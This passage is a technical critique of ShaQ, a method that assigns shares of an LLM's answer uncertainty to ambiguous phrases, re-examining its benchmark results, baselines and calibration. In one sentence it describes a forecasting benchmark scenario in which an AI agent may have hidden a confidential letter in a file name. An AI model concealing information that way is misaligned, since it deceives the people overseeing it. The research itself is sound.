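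On AmbiEnt ShaQ leads by more than 0.2 with all three models, which is far too much for chance. Much of that lead may come from the Localizer, the model that marks the ambiguous phrases, and not from the entropies. Lee and colleagues give separate results for the AmbiEnt items in which the Localizer marked two or more phrases, and the AUROCs they report fit a subset of 36 ambiguous items and 11 clear ones. Suppose one never asked the model for an answer and just gave an item a score of 1 if it had two or more marked phrases and 0 otherwise. The AUROC of that rule would be

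$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{36}{75} - \frac{11}{75}\Big) = 0.667$$

This is higher than the AUROC of every method Lee and colleagues compared with ShaQ on these items. Their tables include no baseline of this kind.

The entropies do add information. The rule above gives the same score to all 47 items that have several marked phrases, whereas on those items ShaQ's sum has an AUROC of 0.801 and input clarification ensembling has 0.534. With only 11 clear items, the standard error is about 0.07, but ShaQ's lead is still too large to attribute to chance.

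### The older method's own results

Hou and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.717 for input clarification ensembling on AmbigQA. That is well above the 0.607 that Lee and colleagues measured for the same method, and also above ShaQ's 0.658. The two groups set the method up differently:

| | Hou and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Answers per clarification | 10 | 5 |
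| Sampling temperature (higher is more random) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Examples shown to the clarifying model | The 16 most similar questions | 3 fixed ones |
| AUROC | 0.717 | 0.607 |

The difference in examples may matter most, though it is hard to say. A prompt with 16 similar questions and their clarifications strongly indicates what AmbigQA's annotators count as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues gave ShaQ and the older method the same three examples, which is fair to both but means that ShaQ beat a weaker version of the older method. A small Llama model that Hou and colleagues trained on AmbigQA to write the clarifications also did better than ShaQ, with an AUROC of 0.671.

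Using the dataset's own clarifications raised the older method's AUROC to 0.898, so writing better clarifications offers a much larger gain than any difference between the two methods. ShaQ's limit of three readings per phrase may be one reason its clarifications fall short. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports 2,460 specific questions for 575 ambiguous ones in AmbigQA, or about 4.3 each, so a question with a single ambiguous phrase will often have more readings than ShaQ can list.

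When Hou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the clarifications, clear questions scored an average of 0.28 rather than zero, and ambiguous ones averaged 0.67. The bias from small samples probably accounts for some of that 0.28.

The mixture entropy, the total the method starts from, predicted wrong answers better than the entropy of the answers to the original question did. Its AUROC was 0.723 on trivia questions and 0.897 on school mathematics, compared with 0.638 and 0.882.

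### What flagging everything would score

Lee and colleagues also report F1 scores, which need a cut-off above which an input counts as ambiguous. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that really are ambiguous, recall is the fraction of ambiguous inputs that get flagged, and F1 is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. A program that flags every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the proportion $p$ of ambiguous inputs, so

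$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The baseline is 0.667 on balanced data. Min, Michael and colleagues found in *AmbigQA* that over half of the questions in their source collection are ambiguous, so the baseline is slightly higher on a random sample of those questions. In the AmbiEnt subset with several marked phrases, $p$ is 36/47 and the baseline is 0.867.

| Test | Flagging everything | ShaQ, sum | ShaQ, largest share | Input clarification ensembling | Leave-one-out, sum |
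|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.573 | 0.661 |
| AmbiEnt, several phrases | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.596 | 0.854 |

On AmbigQA, ShaQ's F1 is modestly higher than the baseline of flagging everything, and the older method's F1 is lower. On the subset, ShaQ's sum does no better than a program that ignores its input.

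That last comparison understates ShaQ's performance, though. An F1 of 0.866 on these 47 items corresponds to flagging 31 of them, 29 correctly. A user would much prefer that to 47 warnings, 11 of them false. The two have nearly the same F1 because ambiguous items are so common in the subset, but their AUROCs differ, at 0.801 for ShaQ and 0.5 for flagging every item.

For AmbigQA questions with several marked phrases, Lee and colleagues report only F1 scores. They don't give the proportion of ambiguous questions, so there is no baseline to compare the scores with. With GPT-4, ShaQ's sum scored 0.842, leave-one-out attribution 0.825, and input clarification ensembling 0.750. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, input clarification ensembling scored higher than ShaQ's sum, 0.807 to 0.793.

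### The comparison with leave-one-out attribution

Lee and colleagues present leave-one-out attribution as the test of whether Shapley averaging matters. Its AUROC on AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4 mini is 0.490, compared with 0.777 for ShaQ, and they credit the difference to how ShaQ handles interactions between phrases.

Interactions between marked phrases can't explain a gap that large, because 103 of the 150 items have at most one marked phrase. When an input has only one, that phrase is both the first and the last to be added, so its leave-one-out score and its Shapley share are the same quantity.

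The rule could account for at most slightly more than half of the reported AUROC gap of 0.287. Suppose both scores came from the same grid of answers. They would be equal for the 103 items, and for the other 47 the leave-one-out sum would be at least as large as ShaQ's. The AUROC compares each of the 75 ambiguous items with each of the 75 clear ones, for 5,625 comparisons in total. Raising an item's score can lower the AUROC only if the item is clear, and only 11 clear items have several phrases. At most $11 \times 75 = 825$ comparisons could therefore go worse for leave-one-out attribution, which would lower its AUROC by at most 0.147. At least 0.140 of the gap must then have another cause.

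The likely cause is that Lee and colleagues estimated the leave-one-out scores from separate answers to partly clarified prompts. They mention an optional rerun of leave-one-out attribution that took about 7,900 requests, whereas computing the scores from ShaQ's grid would have taken none. For an input with one phrase, the partly clarified prompt is the original prompt, so the leave-one-out score starts from the raw-prompt entropy, while ShaQ's starts from the mixture entropy. In the earlier "The Flash" example, where the model always answers the original question with the same actor, leave-one-out attribution would give the title 0 bits, while ShaQ gives it 1 bit.

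The F1 scores suggest the same thing. On AmbiEnt, the F1 score of 0.661 (0.6607 before rounding) is what results from flagging 149 of the 150 items, including all 75 clear ones. Items with no marked phrases all score zero, so if the Localizer left two or more items unmarked, the one item below the cut-off must have scored below zero. Negative scores are possible with separate queries but not with ShaQ's grid.

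These results are therefore good evidence for using one shared grid of answers, but little evidence for or against the Shapley value. One could compare the two rules by calculating both from the same grid, without generating new answers.

Lee and colleagues also show five examples in which ShaQ highlights sensible phrases and leave-one-out attribution does not. In one, the Localizer wrongly marked "about two weeks" as ambiguous, and ShaQ gave the phrase a near-zero share of the uncertainty. For the AmbiEnt examples, they compare the attributions with labels for whether the ambiguity is in the first sentence, the second or both.

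Those labels could be used to test properly whether the attributions locate the ambiguity. The ambiguous items divide equally among the three cases, so 50 of them have the ambiguity in one known sentence. One could count how often the largest share falls in that sentence and compare the result with choosing a marked phrase at random. The test would be coarse, but it would use the shares themselves, and the data already exist.

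### Rewriting questions with the help of the shares

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the shares identify the right phrases, because it tests whether they help a user revise a question. A language model plays the user. It receives an ambiguous AmbigQA question with the scores from one method, then rewrites the question. ShaQ's scores include a share for each phrase, while the other methods score only the question as a whole. Lee and colleagues then measure how much the entropy of the answers falls and how many words changed.

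They chose questions that either ShaQ or the other methods had scored as highly uncertain. The averages imply that there were 33 of them.

| Scores given to the rewriting model | Entropy after rewriting | Fall in entropy | Words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | 0.337 | 0.039 | 5.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.342 | 0.033 | 6.5 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.383 | −0.008 | 7.5 |
| Input clarification ensembling | 0.439 | −0.063 | 6.8 |

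("Deep ensembles" here means one model given several different sets of examples.)

ShaQ comes first on both measures, but the effects are small. The entropy started at about 0.375, and the rewriting removed a tenth of it. ShaQ's lead over semantic entropy is 0.006 per question, or about 0.2 in total over all 33 questions. If one of ten identical answers to a question moved to a different cluster, that question's entropy would rise by 0.47 bits (0.33 nats), which could reverse the order of the top two methods.

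Lee and colleagues repeat the comparison on five other selections of questions, and ShaQ has the largest fall and the fewest edits in each. The selections overlap heavily, so these results are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. The effect is largest on the about 14 questions in which some phrase had a share above 1, where the fall was 0.125 with ShaQ and 0.112 with semantic entropy.

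The instructions to the rewriting model also differed. With ShaQ's scores, it was told to prefer edits around the phrases with larger shares and to treat those phrases as priorities for "minimal clarification". The instructions for the other methods included neither request. A model told to make minimal changes will probably change fewer words, whatever the shares are.

A better control would keep ShaQ's instructions and phrases but assign the shares at random. If the rewriting model did equally well with random shares, the benefit would come from listing the phrases. The experiment also doesn't check whether the new question is the one the user meant to ask. A rewrite that picks the wrong series of "The Flash" lowers the entropy as much as one that picks the right one.

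### Cases from medical dialogue

The evidence from medicine consists of selected examples. Lee and colleagues ran ShaQ on a small number of interviews from MediTOD, a collection of 213 staged conversations in which medical professionals play both doctor and patient. They discuss about a dozen marked phrases.

In some of these, later turns show that the phrase was unclear. After the patient calls the phlegm "pretty dark", the doctor asks whether there was blood in it. In another interview, ShaQ marks a statement that a child was first "noted to have a fever yesterday". This leaves open when the fever began, and the next turn shows that it had lasted several days. ShaQ also marks doctors' phrases, such as a question about "anybody in the home", which leaves unclear whether recent visitors count.

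These are plausible catches, and a doctor might well want to see them. But Lee and colleagues don't report how many marked phrases caused no trouble, or how many misunderstandings went unmarked. Doctors often ask follow-up questions when taking a history, so some will follow a marked phrase by coincidence. One could estimate how many by comparing how often doctors ask for clarification after marked and unmarked phrases.

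### Inputs with a known source of uncertainty

Earlier work deliberately introduced uncertainty in known places, though mostly outside language models. Watson and colleagues first looked at examples, as Lee and colleagues later did. Watson's group trained a classifier on film reviews and picked two on which it was very uncertain. In one, the highlighted words included "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", which is mixed praise. Two reviews judged by eye show only that the method can produce sensible output.

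Their next test used four small datasets with numerical inputs, three of which contained medical or sonar measurements. When they added noise to one input in the test data, that input received large shares of the entropy, some positive and some negative. They also ran simulations in which a formula gives the correct shares. The estimates mostly approached the correct values as the amount of data grew, but no single way of filling in missing inputs was always best.

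In a third test, only five of ten inputs affected the variance of the outcome. After Watson and colleagues deleted half of the data at random, an input that affected the variance still had a 68% chance of ranking above one that did not.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic version of the altered-input test in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They moved one input at a time to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether its rank in the attribution rose. On measurements of wine, the rank rose clearly for three methods that involve no random sampling. It fell on average for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples. Schiller and colleagues had expected SHAP to do badly because they calculate shares of uncertainty from the variance of ordinary attributions, and random error in those attributions inflates the variance. The result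 is therefore a warning about combining random sampling with this variance calculation, more than about Shapley values themselves.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is AmbigInst, a dataset that Hou and colleagues built with ChatGPT. It pairs ambiguous instructions with clear inputs. For example, one instruction is to arrange the objects on a table in ascending order, and the input lists each object's size, weight, date of manufacture and price. When Hou and colleagues clarified the instructions, the resulting scores separated ambiguous instructions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy. They did not also clarify the inputs, though the dataset would allow it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would attribute the uncertainty to the instruction rather than the input.

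### Tests a user can run

To test these shares, one can remove a detail from a question that the model always answers the same way, so that the source of the new uncertainty is known. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses pairs of clear and ambiguous questions from existing datasets. For example, dropping "in Russia" from "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" makes the question ambiguous. *CLAMBER* (2024) draws on collections in which the ambiguous word is part of the data, such as puns annotated with their meanings.

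If the Localizer marks only the planted phrase, that phrase gets the whole total under any division rule, so the test checks only the Localizer. Planting two ambiguities whose correct shares follow from the answers also tests the division. In the question about whether the museum is open on the holiday, each phrase should get 0.406 bits. A test that only checks which phrase ranks first should use enough questions to rule out luck. With three phrases per question, a random ranking puts the planted one first a third of the time, and it does so in 12 or more of 20 questions in only about one of every 80 runs of the test.

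The opposite test is to add a phrase that can't affect the answer. A user might write "I'm asking this on a train" and supply three clarifications that name different destinations. The correct share is zero, and the shares of the other phrases should not change. The estimate will be a little above zero because of the small-sample bias. If it is as high as the share of a phrase that the user planned to clarify, the sample is too small to be useful.

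Rerunning the whole procedure shows how stable the ranking is. Schiller and colleagues found that two runs of SHAP on the wine data gave lists of shares with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means that the lists are proportional), but the correlation between the rankings was almost exactly zero. A user who reads only the top of the list should therefore compare rankings, or count how often the same phrase comes first. Rerunning the stages separately also helps. If the ranking changes when the model only writes new answers, more answers will help stabilize it, but they won't if it changes only when the Generator writes new clarifications.

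Attributions can be stable without being accurate. On images of handwritten digits, every method that Schiller and colleagues tried gave nearly identical rankings from run to run, but all of them failed the altered-input test.

Random shares are a useful baseline for any test of this sort. The tester divides the same total among the same phrases at random, then repeats the task the Shapley shares are meant to help with, such as choosing which phrase to clarify. Leave-one-out scores from the same grid are another baseline. If they lead to the same choices as the Shapley shares, the user can use leave-one-out, which is simpler.

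The last test is to clarify the top-ranked phrase and collect new answers. Reusing the grid's answers would always confirm the shares, because the shares were computed from them. Averaged over the readings, entropy should fall by the value of clarifying that phrase alone, which is usually smaller than its share (0.311 bits against 0.406 in the museum question). The fall should be measured from the mixture entropy, since the raw-prompt entropy may already be zero. Clarifying the lowest-ranked phrase in the same way provides a control, and over a few dozen questions the top-ranked phrases should produce clearly larger falls.

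## What the attributions say about calibration and trust in the answer

Shapley shares can add up exactly to the model's entropy, a property called efficiency, even when that entropy is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Efficiency is therefore no evidence that the model's confidence is reliable. Suppose a model names the right actor for each of the two television series called "The Flash", so the title gets 1 bit and no entropy remains after clarification. If the model named a different wrong actor for each series, both values would be the same, but its accuracy would be 0% instead of 100%.

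Neither of the two main papers on clarification measures calibration. Hou and colleagues write that their method builds on the well-calibrated predictions of language models, and they cite earlier studies that found such models relatively well calibrated when properly prompted. This assumption is less safe for assistants, which Nakkiran and colleagues found are often overconfident. Lee and colleagues test whether ShaQ detects ambiguous inputs and whether its shares help a model rewrite them.

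### A model that favours one reading

Suppose a question has one ambiguous phrase with two readings, each of which leads to a single certain answer. Without a clarification, the model gives the first reading's answer 90% of the time and the second's 10% of the time. The raw-prompt entropy is 0.47 bits. ShaQ weights the readings equally, so the phrase's share is 1 bit.

Whether this model is calibrated depends on how often its users mean each reading. The model gives the first answer a confidence of 0.9. If users are evenly split between the two readings, that answer is right only half the time. The model is then badly overconfident, and the share of 1 bit reveals uncertainty that the raw-prompt entropy understates. If 90% of users mean the first reading, the answer is right 90% of the time, so the model is calibrated. In that case, 0.47 bits is the correct uncertainty about which answer the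 user wants, and equal weighting overstates it by 0.53 bits.

The model's answers are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on those answers can distinguish the cases. That requires a record of what users meant, for example from their follow-up messages.

With such a record, we can use log loss to tell which set of weights is the better forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the answer the user wanted. When users divide evenly between the readings, the average log loss is 1.74 bits for the model's own 90–10 split and 1 bit for equal weights. When 90% of users mean the first reading, it is 0.47 bits for the model's split and still 1 bit for equal weights. The two forecasts tie when about 73% of users mean the first reading.

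### What recalibration does to the shares

A common remedy for overconfidence is to raise the temperature, a number $T$ that flattens the model's probabilities when it is above 1. With two possible answers, this method divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the model's probabilities best fit the answers to a set of questions with known answers.

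With two possible answers, entropy depends only on how far the odds are from even. Changing the temperature changes all the entropies but keeps their order, because it never changes which of two sets of odds is further from even. The order of the Shapley shares may still change, depending on the number of units.

Consider attribution by deletion, where $v(A)$ is the entropy of the answers to a prompt that contains only the units in $A$. With two units, the values of the empty and full coalitions cancel when one share is subtracted from the other:

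$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(1) - v(2)$$

The order of the shares is the order of two entropies, so the temperature cannot reverse it. With three units, the difference is

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,3) - v(2,3)\big]$$

The halves come from subtracting the weights in $\phi_2$ from those in $\phi_1$. The value $v(1)$ has a weight of 1/3 in $\phi_1$, for unit 1 joining the empty coalition, and −1/6 in $\phi_2$, for unit 2 joining unit 1, so the difference is 1/2. The value $v(1,3)$ has a weight of 1/6 in $\phi_1$ and −1/3 in $\phi_2$, which also gives 1/2. By symmetry, $v(2)$ and $v(2,3)$ get weights of −1/2, and every other value cancels.

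The two bracketed terms can have opposite signs, and temperature scaling can shrink one more than the other. Suppose a model is given up to three facts about a patient (a cough, a fever and recent travel) and answers whether to order a test.

| Facts in the prompt | Odds of "yes" | Entropy (bits) | Odds at temperature 2 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 1.00 |
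| Fever | 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 2 to 1 | 0.92 |
| Cough and travel | 100 to 1 | 0.08 | 10 to 1 | 0.44 |
| Fever and travel | 25 to 1 | 0.24 | 5 to 1 | 0.65 |

The cough's share is 0.06 bits larger than the fever's before recalibration and 0.06 bits smaller afterwards. The ranking of the two facts changes even though each set of shares adds up exactly to its own total.

With three possible answers, changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of even two units, because it can reverse which of two distributions has the higher entropy. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit at every temperature, while probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have 0.92 bits at a temperature of 1 and 1.39 bits at a temperature of 2.

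ShaQ needs a separate argument, because it averages several entropies for each coalition. In its smallest case, two phrases have two readings each and the answer is yes or no. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of "yes" under reading $i$ of the first phrase and reading $j$ of the second. The phrase whose two readings have average probabilities further apart gets the larger share, and this is the first phrase exactly when

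$$(p_{11} - p_{22})(p_{12} - p_{21}) > 0$$

Changing the temperature within each cell of the grid doesn't change the sign of either bracket, so the order stays the same. ShaQ allows three readings per phrase, and the argument doesn't extend to that case. In general, recalibrating the probabilities before computing the shares is safer than rescaling the shares afterwards.

### Uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions

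The raw spread of a model's answers is hard to interpret when the question is ambiguous, because it mixes missing knowledge with doubt about what the user meant. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov and colleagues (2025) proved that scores based on agreement between answers or between models are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty, according to Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. Tomov and colleagues also found that the scores did little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

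*Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026) measures the damage with 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacks a necessary detail. The study compares 16 uncertainty scores on five models by discarding the most uncertain answers first and tracking the quality of the rest. The resulting prediction rejection ratio is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding all the wrong answers first. The table gives averages over the five models.

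| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The uncertainty score is too high when a question has several acceptable answers and the model knows them all. It is often too low when the question leaves out a detail, because the model settles on one reading. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on none of the 539 ambiguous questions, and the highest rate for any model was 3.5%. However, the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions.

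Newer reasoning models had the same problem. Adding ambiguous questions lowered GPT-5.4's ratio from 0.745 to 0.435 with a score based on how much its answers differed, but only from 0.625 to 0.577 with its stated confidence. GPT-5.6's ratio fell from 0.583 to 0.250 with the score based on differing answers and from 0.478 to 0.387 with stated confidence. Asking such a model how sure it is may therefore be a useful check alongside the entropy.

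In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn clear medical exam questions into vague ones by removing clinical details, replacing specific terms with broader ones, or introducing mild contradictions. Semantic entropy barely separated the clear versions from the vague ones, with AUROCs from 0.445 to 0.619 across four models and three datasets. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations scored from 0.887 to almost 1.

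That classifier's success may partly reflect GPT-4o's style of rewriting. On AmbigQA, where people wrote the questions, Staliūnaitė and colleagues reached only 0.69 to 0.73 in predicting ambiguity. With one model, the medical classifier ranked the questions in a dataset outside its training data almost perfectly (0.999), but its predicted probabilities of ambiguity had a calibration error of 0.25.

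### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Knowing that a question is ambiguous can help interpret the entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues (June 2026) trained small networks to predict from uncertainty scores whether a language model's answer was wrong. They also trained one network for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and combined the two networks' outputs according to a label or an estimate of ambiguity. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for one model, Qwen3-14B. "Iterative mutual information" is a score for how much a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones.

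| Dataset | Uncertainty scores used | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | Six scores together | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but that seems unlikely to explain the last row, where the labels didn't help at all and the prediction nearly tripled the ratio. The ambiguity predictor probably also picks up general signs that an answer is wrong. The researchers also chose their settings using the same questions they report results on for these two datasets, which may have inflated the results.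 The gains from AmbigQA's human labels, 0.05 and 0.02, are better evidence that ambiguity itself matters.

The sum of ShaQ's shares could replace the predicted ambiguity in this design. The comparison would show whether adding the shares to ordinary uncertainty scores helps predict errors.

These studies also differ in what they count as an error. *Why Don't You Know?* counts any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count such an answer as right if it fits any accepted reading. One of their example questions is how many levels Pac-Man has, for which both 256 and 21 are acceptable. With semantic entropy alone, the predicted error was 74%, and adding ambiguity information lowered it to zero. A prediction of zero is sensible if either number is acceptable to the user, but far too low if the user had one of them in mind.

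### Tests with known probabilities

A real question usually has one recorded outcome, so nobody can tell whether 70% was the right probability for that question. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) solves this by simulating cases. In one simulation, a memo describes a scientific paper, and a fixed rule with a hidden random adjustment determines whether the paper is accepted. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they can compute the exact probability of acceptance for every memo. Two other simulations concern companies that may default on their debts and an AI agent that may have hidden a confidential letter in a file name.

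The benchmark, released in October 2026, also gives the exact average entropy as the memos reveal less:

| Simulation | Most information (bits) | Less (bits) | Least (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.361 |
| Hidden letter | 0.119 | 0.317 | 0.490 |
| Credit risk | 0.132 | 0.305 | 0.538 |

In peer review, withholding the paper's novelty adds 0.115 bits of entropy, and then withholding its technical validity adds another 0.081. These are the correct contributions for this order of removal. Calculating the entropy for every other combination of facts in the same way would give each fact's exact Shapley share. Comparing these shares with those computed from a language model's probabilities would test the attribution directly, but Dai and colleagues do not make this comparison.

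A calibrated model can still produce incorrect shares. In the simulation, 24.1% of papers get accepted. A model that gives every memo a 24.1% probability of acceptance is perfectly calibrated, but its entropy is always 0.80 bits, so every fact gets a share of zero, even though the full memo actually lowers the uncertainty by 0.63 bits on average. The shares are right only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones for each memo and for each incomplete version of it.

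The benchmark measures this closeness with KL divergence. Without the paper's novelty, the constant forecast, which ignores the memo, is 0.52 bits from the truth. GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.29 bits away when it saw no examples of past decisions. When it saw 50, it was 0.59 bits away, which is worse on average than the constant forecast. The effect of examples varied considerably between simulations, and in credit risk they helped. Adding examples to a prompt can therefore make the probabilities used to compute the shares less accurate.

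### Dividing the loss

Where the right answers are available, the loss-based value function can attribute errors as well as uncertainty. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers and $q$ the model's. Dai and colleagues use the standard relation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y)\big] = H(p^*) + D_{KL}(p^* \,\Vert\, q)$$

The first term is the loss that even a perfect forecast would have, and the second is the part the model could avoid. Shapley values are linear, so a unit's share of the expected loss is the sum of its shares of the two terms.

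This distinguishes the two cases in which the model favours one reading. When users are split evenly between the readings, the model's expected loss is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is real ambiguity and 0.74 bits is overconfidence. Clarifying the phrase removes both parts. When 90% of users mean the first reading, the expected loss is 0.47 bits, and the model can't reduce it without asking which reading the user means. ShaQ attributes 1 bit to the phrase in both cases.

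The loss on a single question is noisy, so it has to be averaged over many users. In this example it is 0.15 bits for a user who means the first reading and 3.32 bits for one who means the second. The loss is infinite if the answer the user wanted never appears among the samples. Dai and colleagues prevent this by limiting the models' probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is finite without such limits. Here it averages 0.41 for evenly divided users, of which 0.16 comes from miscalibration, and 0.09 in the calibrated case.

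One can also try to divide the expected calibration error, but it is defined only over a set of questions, so the units must recur across prompts, like the instructions in a template. The value of a coalition would be the calibration error over the whole set when the prompts include only the instructions in that coalition.

This has two drawbacks. First, calibration error measured on a small sample tends to be too high, and Dai and colleagues found that even the true probabilities had a positive error on a related measure. Second, an instruction can improve calibration by making the model less informative, as the constant 24.1% forecast shows. The log loss and the Brier score penalise that forecast, so they are better quantities to divide.

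### Turning the results into decisions

A high share and a high remaining entropy call for different actions. The table assumes that somebody has also measured the raw-prompt entropy.

| Result | Likely situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase has a high share | Users who mean different things need different answers | Ask about that phrase |
| A phrase has a high share, but the raw answers hardly vary | The model has settled on one reading | Ask, or state the assumed reading with the answer |
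| The entropy stays high after clarification | The model may lack knowledge | Retrieve a reliable source, and abstain if that doesn't help |
| The shares and the remaining entropy are both low | The answers are stable, whether right or wrong | Check accuracy on similar questions with known answers |

Whether asking the user a question is worthwhile depends on more than the share. For the model that favours one reading, asking raises the accuracy of its usual answer from 50% to 100% if users divide evenly between the readings, but only from 90% to 100% if most mean the first. If an extra question is a fifth as bad for the user as a wrong answer, asking is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, although the share is 1 bit in both.

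The shares could make clarifying questions more specific. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks how to treat a red, itchy rash. Their system flags the question as ambiguous and asks for the user's age, symptoms, medical history, medications and recent exposures all at once. The useful detail is a new scented lotion. ShaQ can insert an empty unit for a missing detail, so it could in principle rank these items and ask about only the top one or two.

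High remaining entropy is a reason to retrieve information only if the question has one right answer. In that case, the model should retrieve a source for the reading the user has confirmed. If several answers are acceptable, as with the two factions in the English Civil War, there is no reason to abstain.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to tell these cases apart, by measuring signs of ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence in a model's internal activations at each token of its reasoning. The method locates uncertainty in the model's reasoning and doesn't attribute it to the user's phrases. Unlike ShaQ, it also needs access to the activations.

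A low total means only that the clarifications did not change the answers much. The model may give the same wrong answer under every reading, or the Generator may have missed the reading the user intended. Clear wording does not guarantee a correct answer either. Liu and colleagues simulated users' clarifications by replacing each flagged question with its original clear version. Accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average, but for one model and dataset it rose from 49% to 59%, which left 41% of the answers wrong.

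The cut-offs for these decisions should come from labelled questions like the ones the system will face. For example, if the model answers 30 of 200 clarified questions wrongly when the remaining entropy is below 0.1 bits, an answer in this group has about a 15% chance of being wrong, even if its entropy is close to zero. Measuring the error rate separately for questions with high and low shares is useful because a model can be calibrated on average but overconfident on ambiguous questions.

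### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words. All three displays applied to the AI's output, whereas ShaQ assigns shares of the uncertainty to parts of the user's input.

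Word highlighting increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step did not increase agreement, but they reduced checking. Participants who saw step scores clicked a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Scores for whole answers and for steps also made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

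The displays differed in appearance and in the source of their scores, as well as in level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence estimates the model generated as text. We therefore can't tell from the study which feature caused which effect.

Highlighting a phrase in the user's own question might work better, since it shows the user what to clarify. But it might also make the answer look more carefully checked than it is. A study could test this with Villavicencio and colleagues' design, showing some participants ShaQ's shares and others the same phrases without shares. It should record whether people clarify the highlighted phrase, still check the answer, and end up with the right answer to the question they meant to ask.
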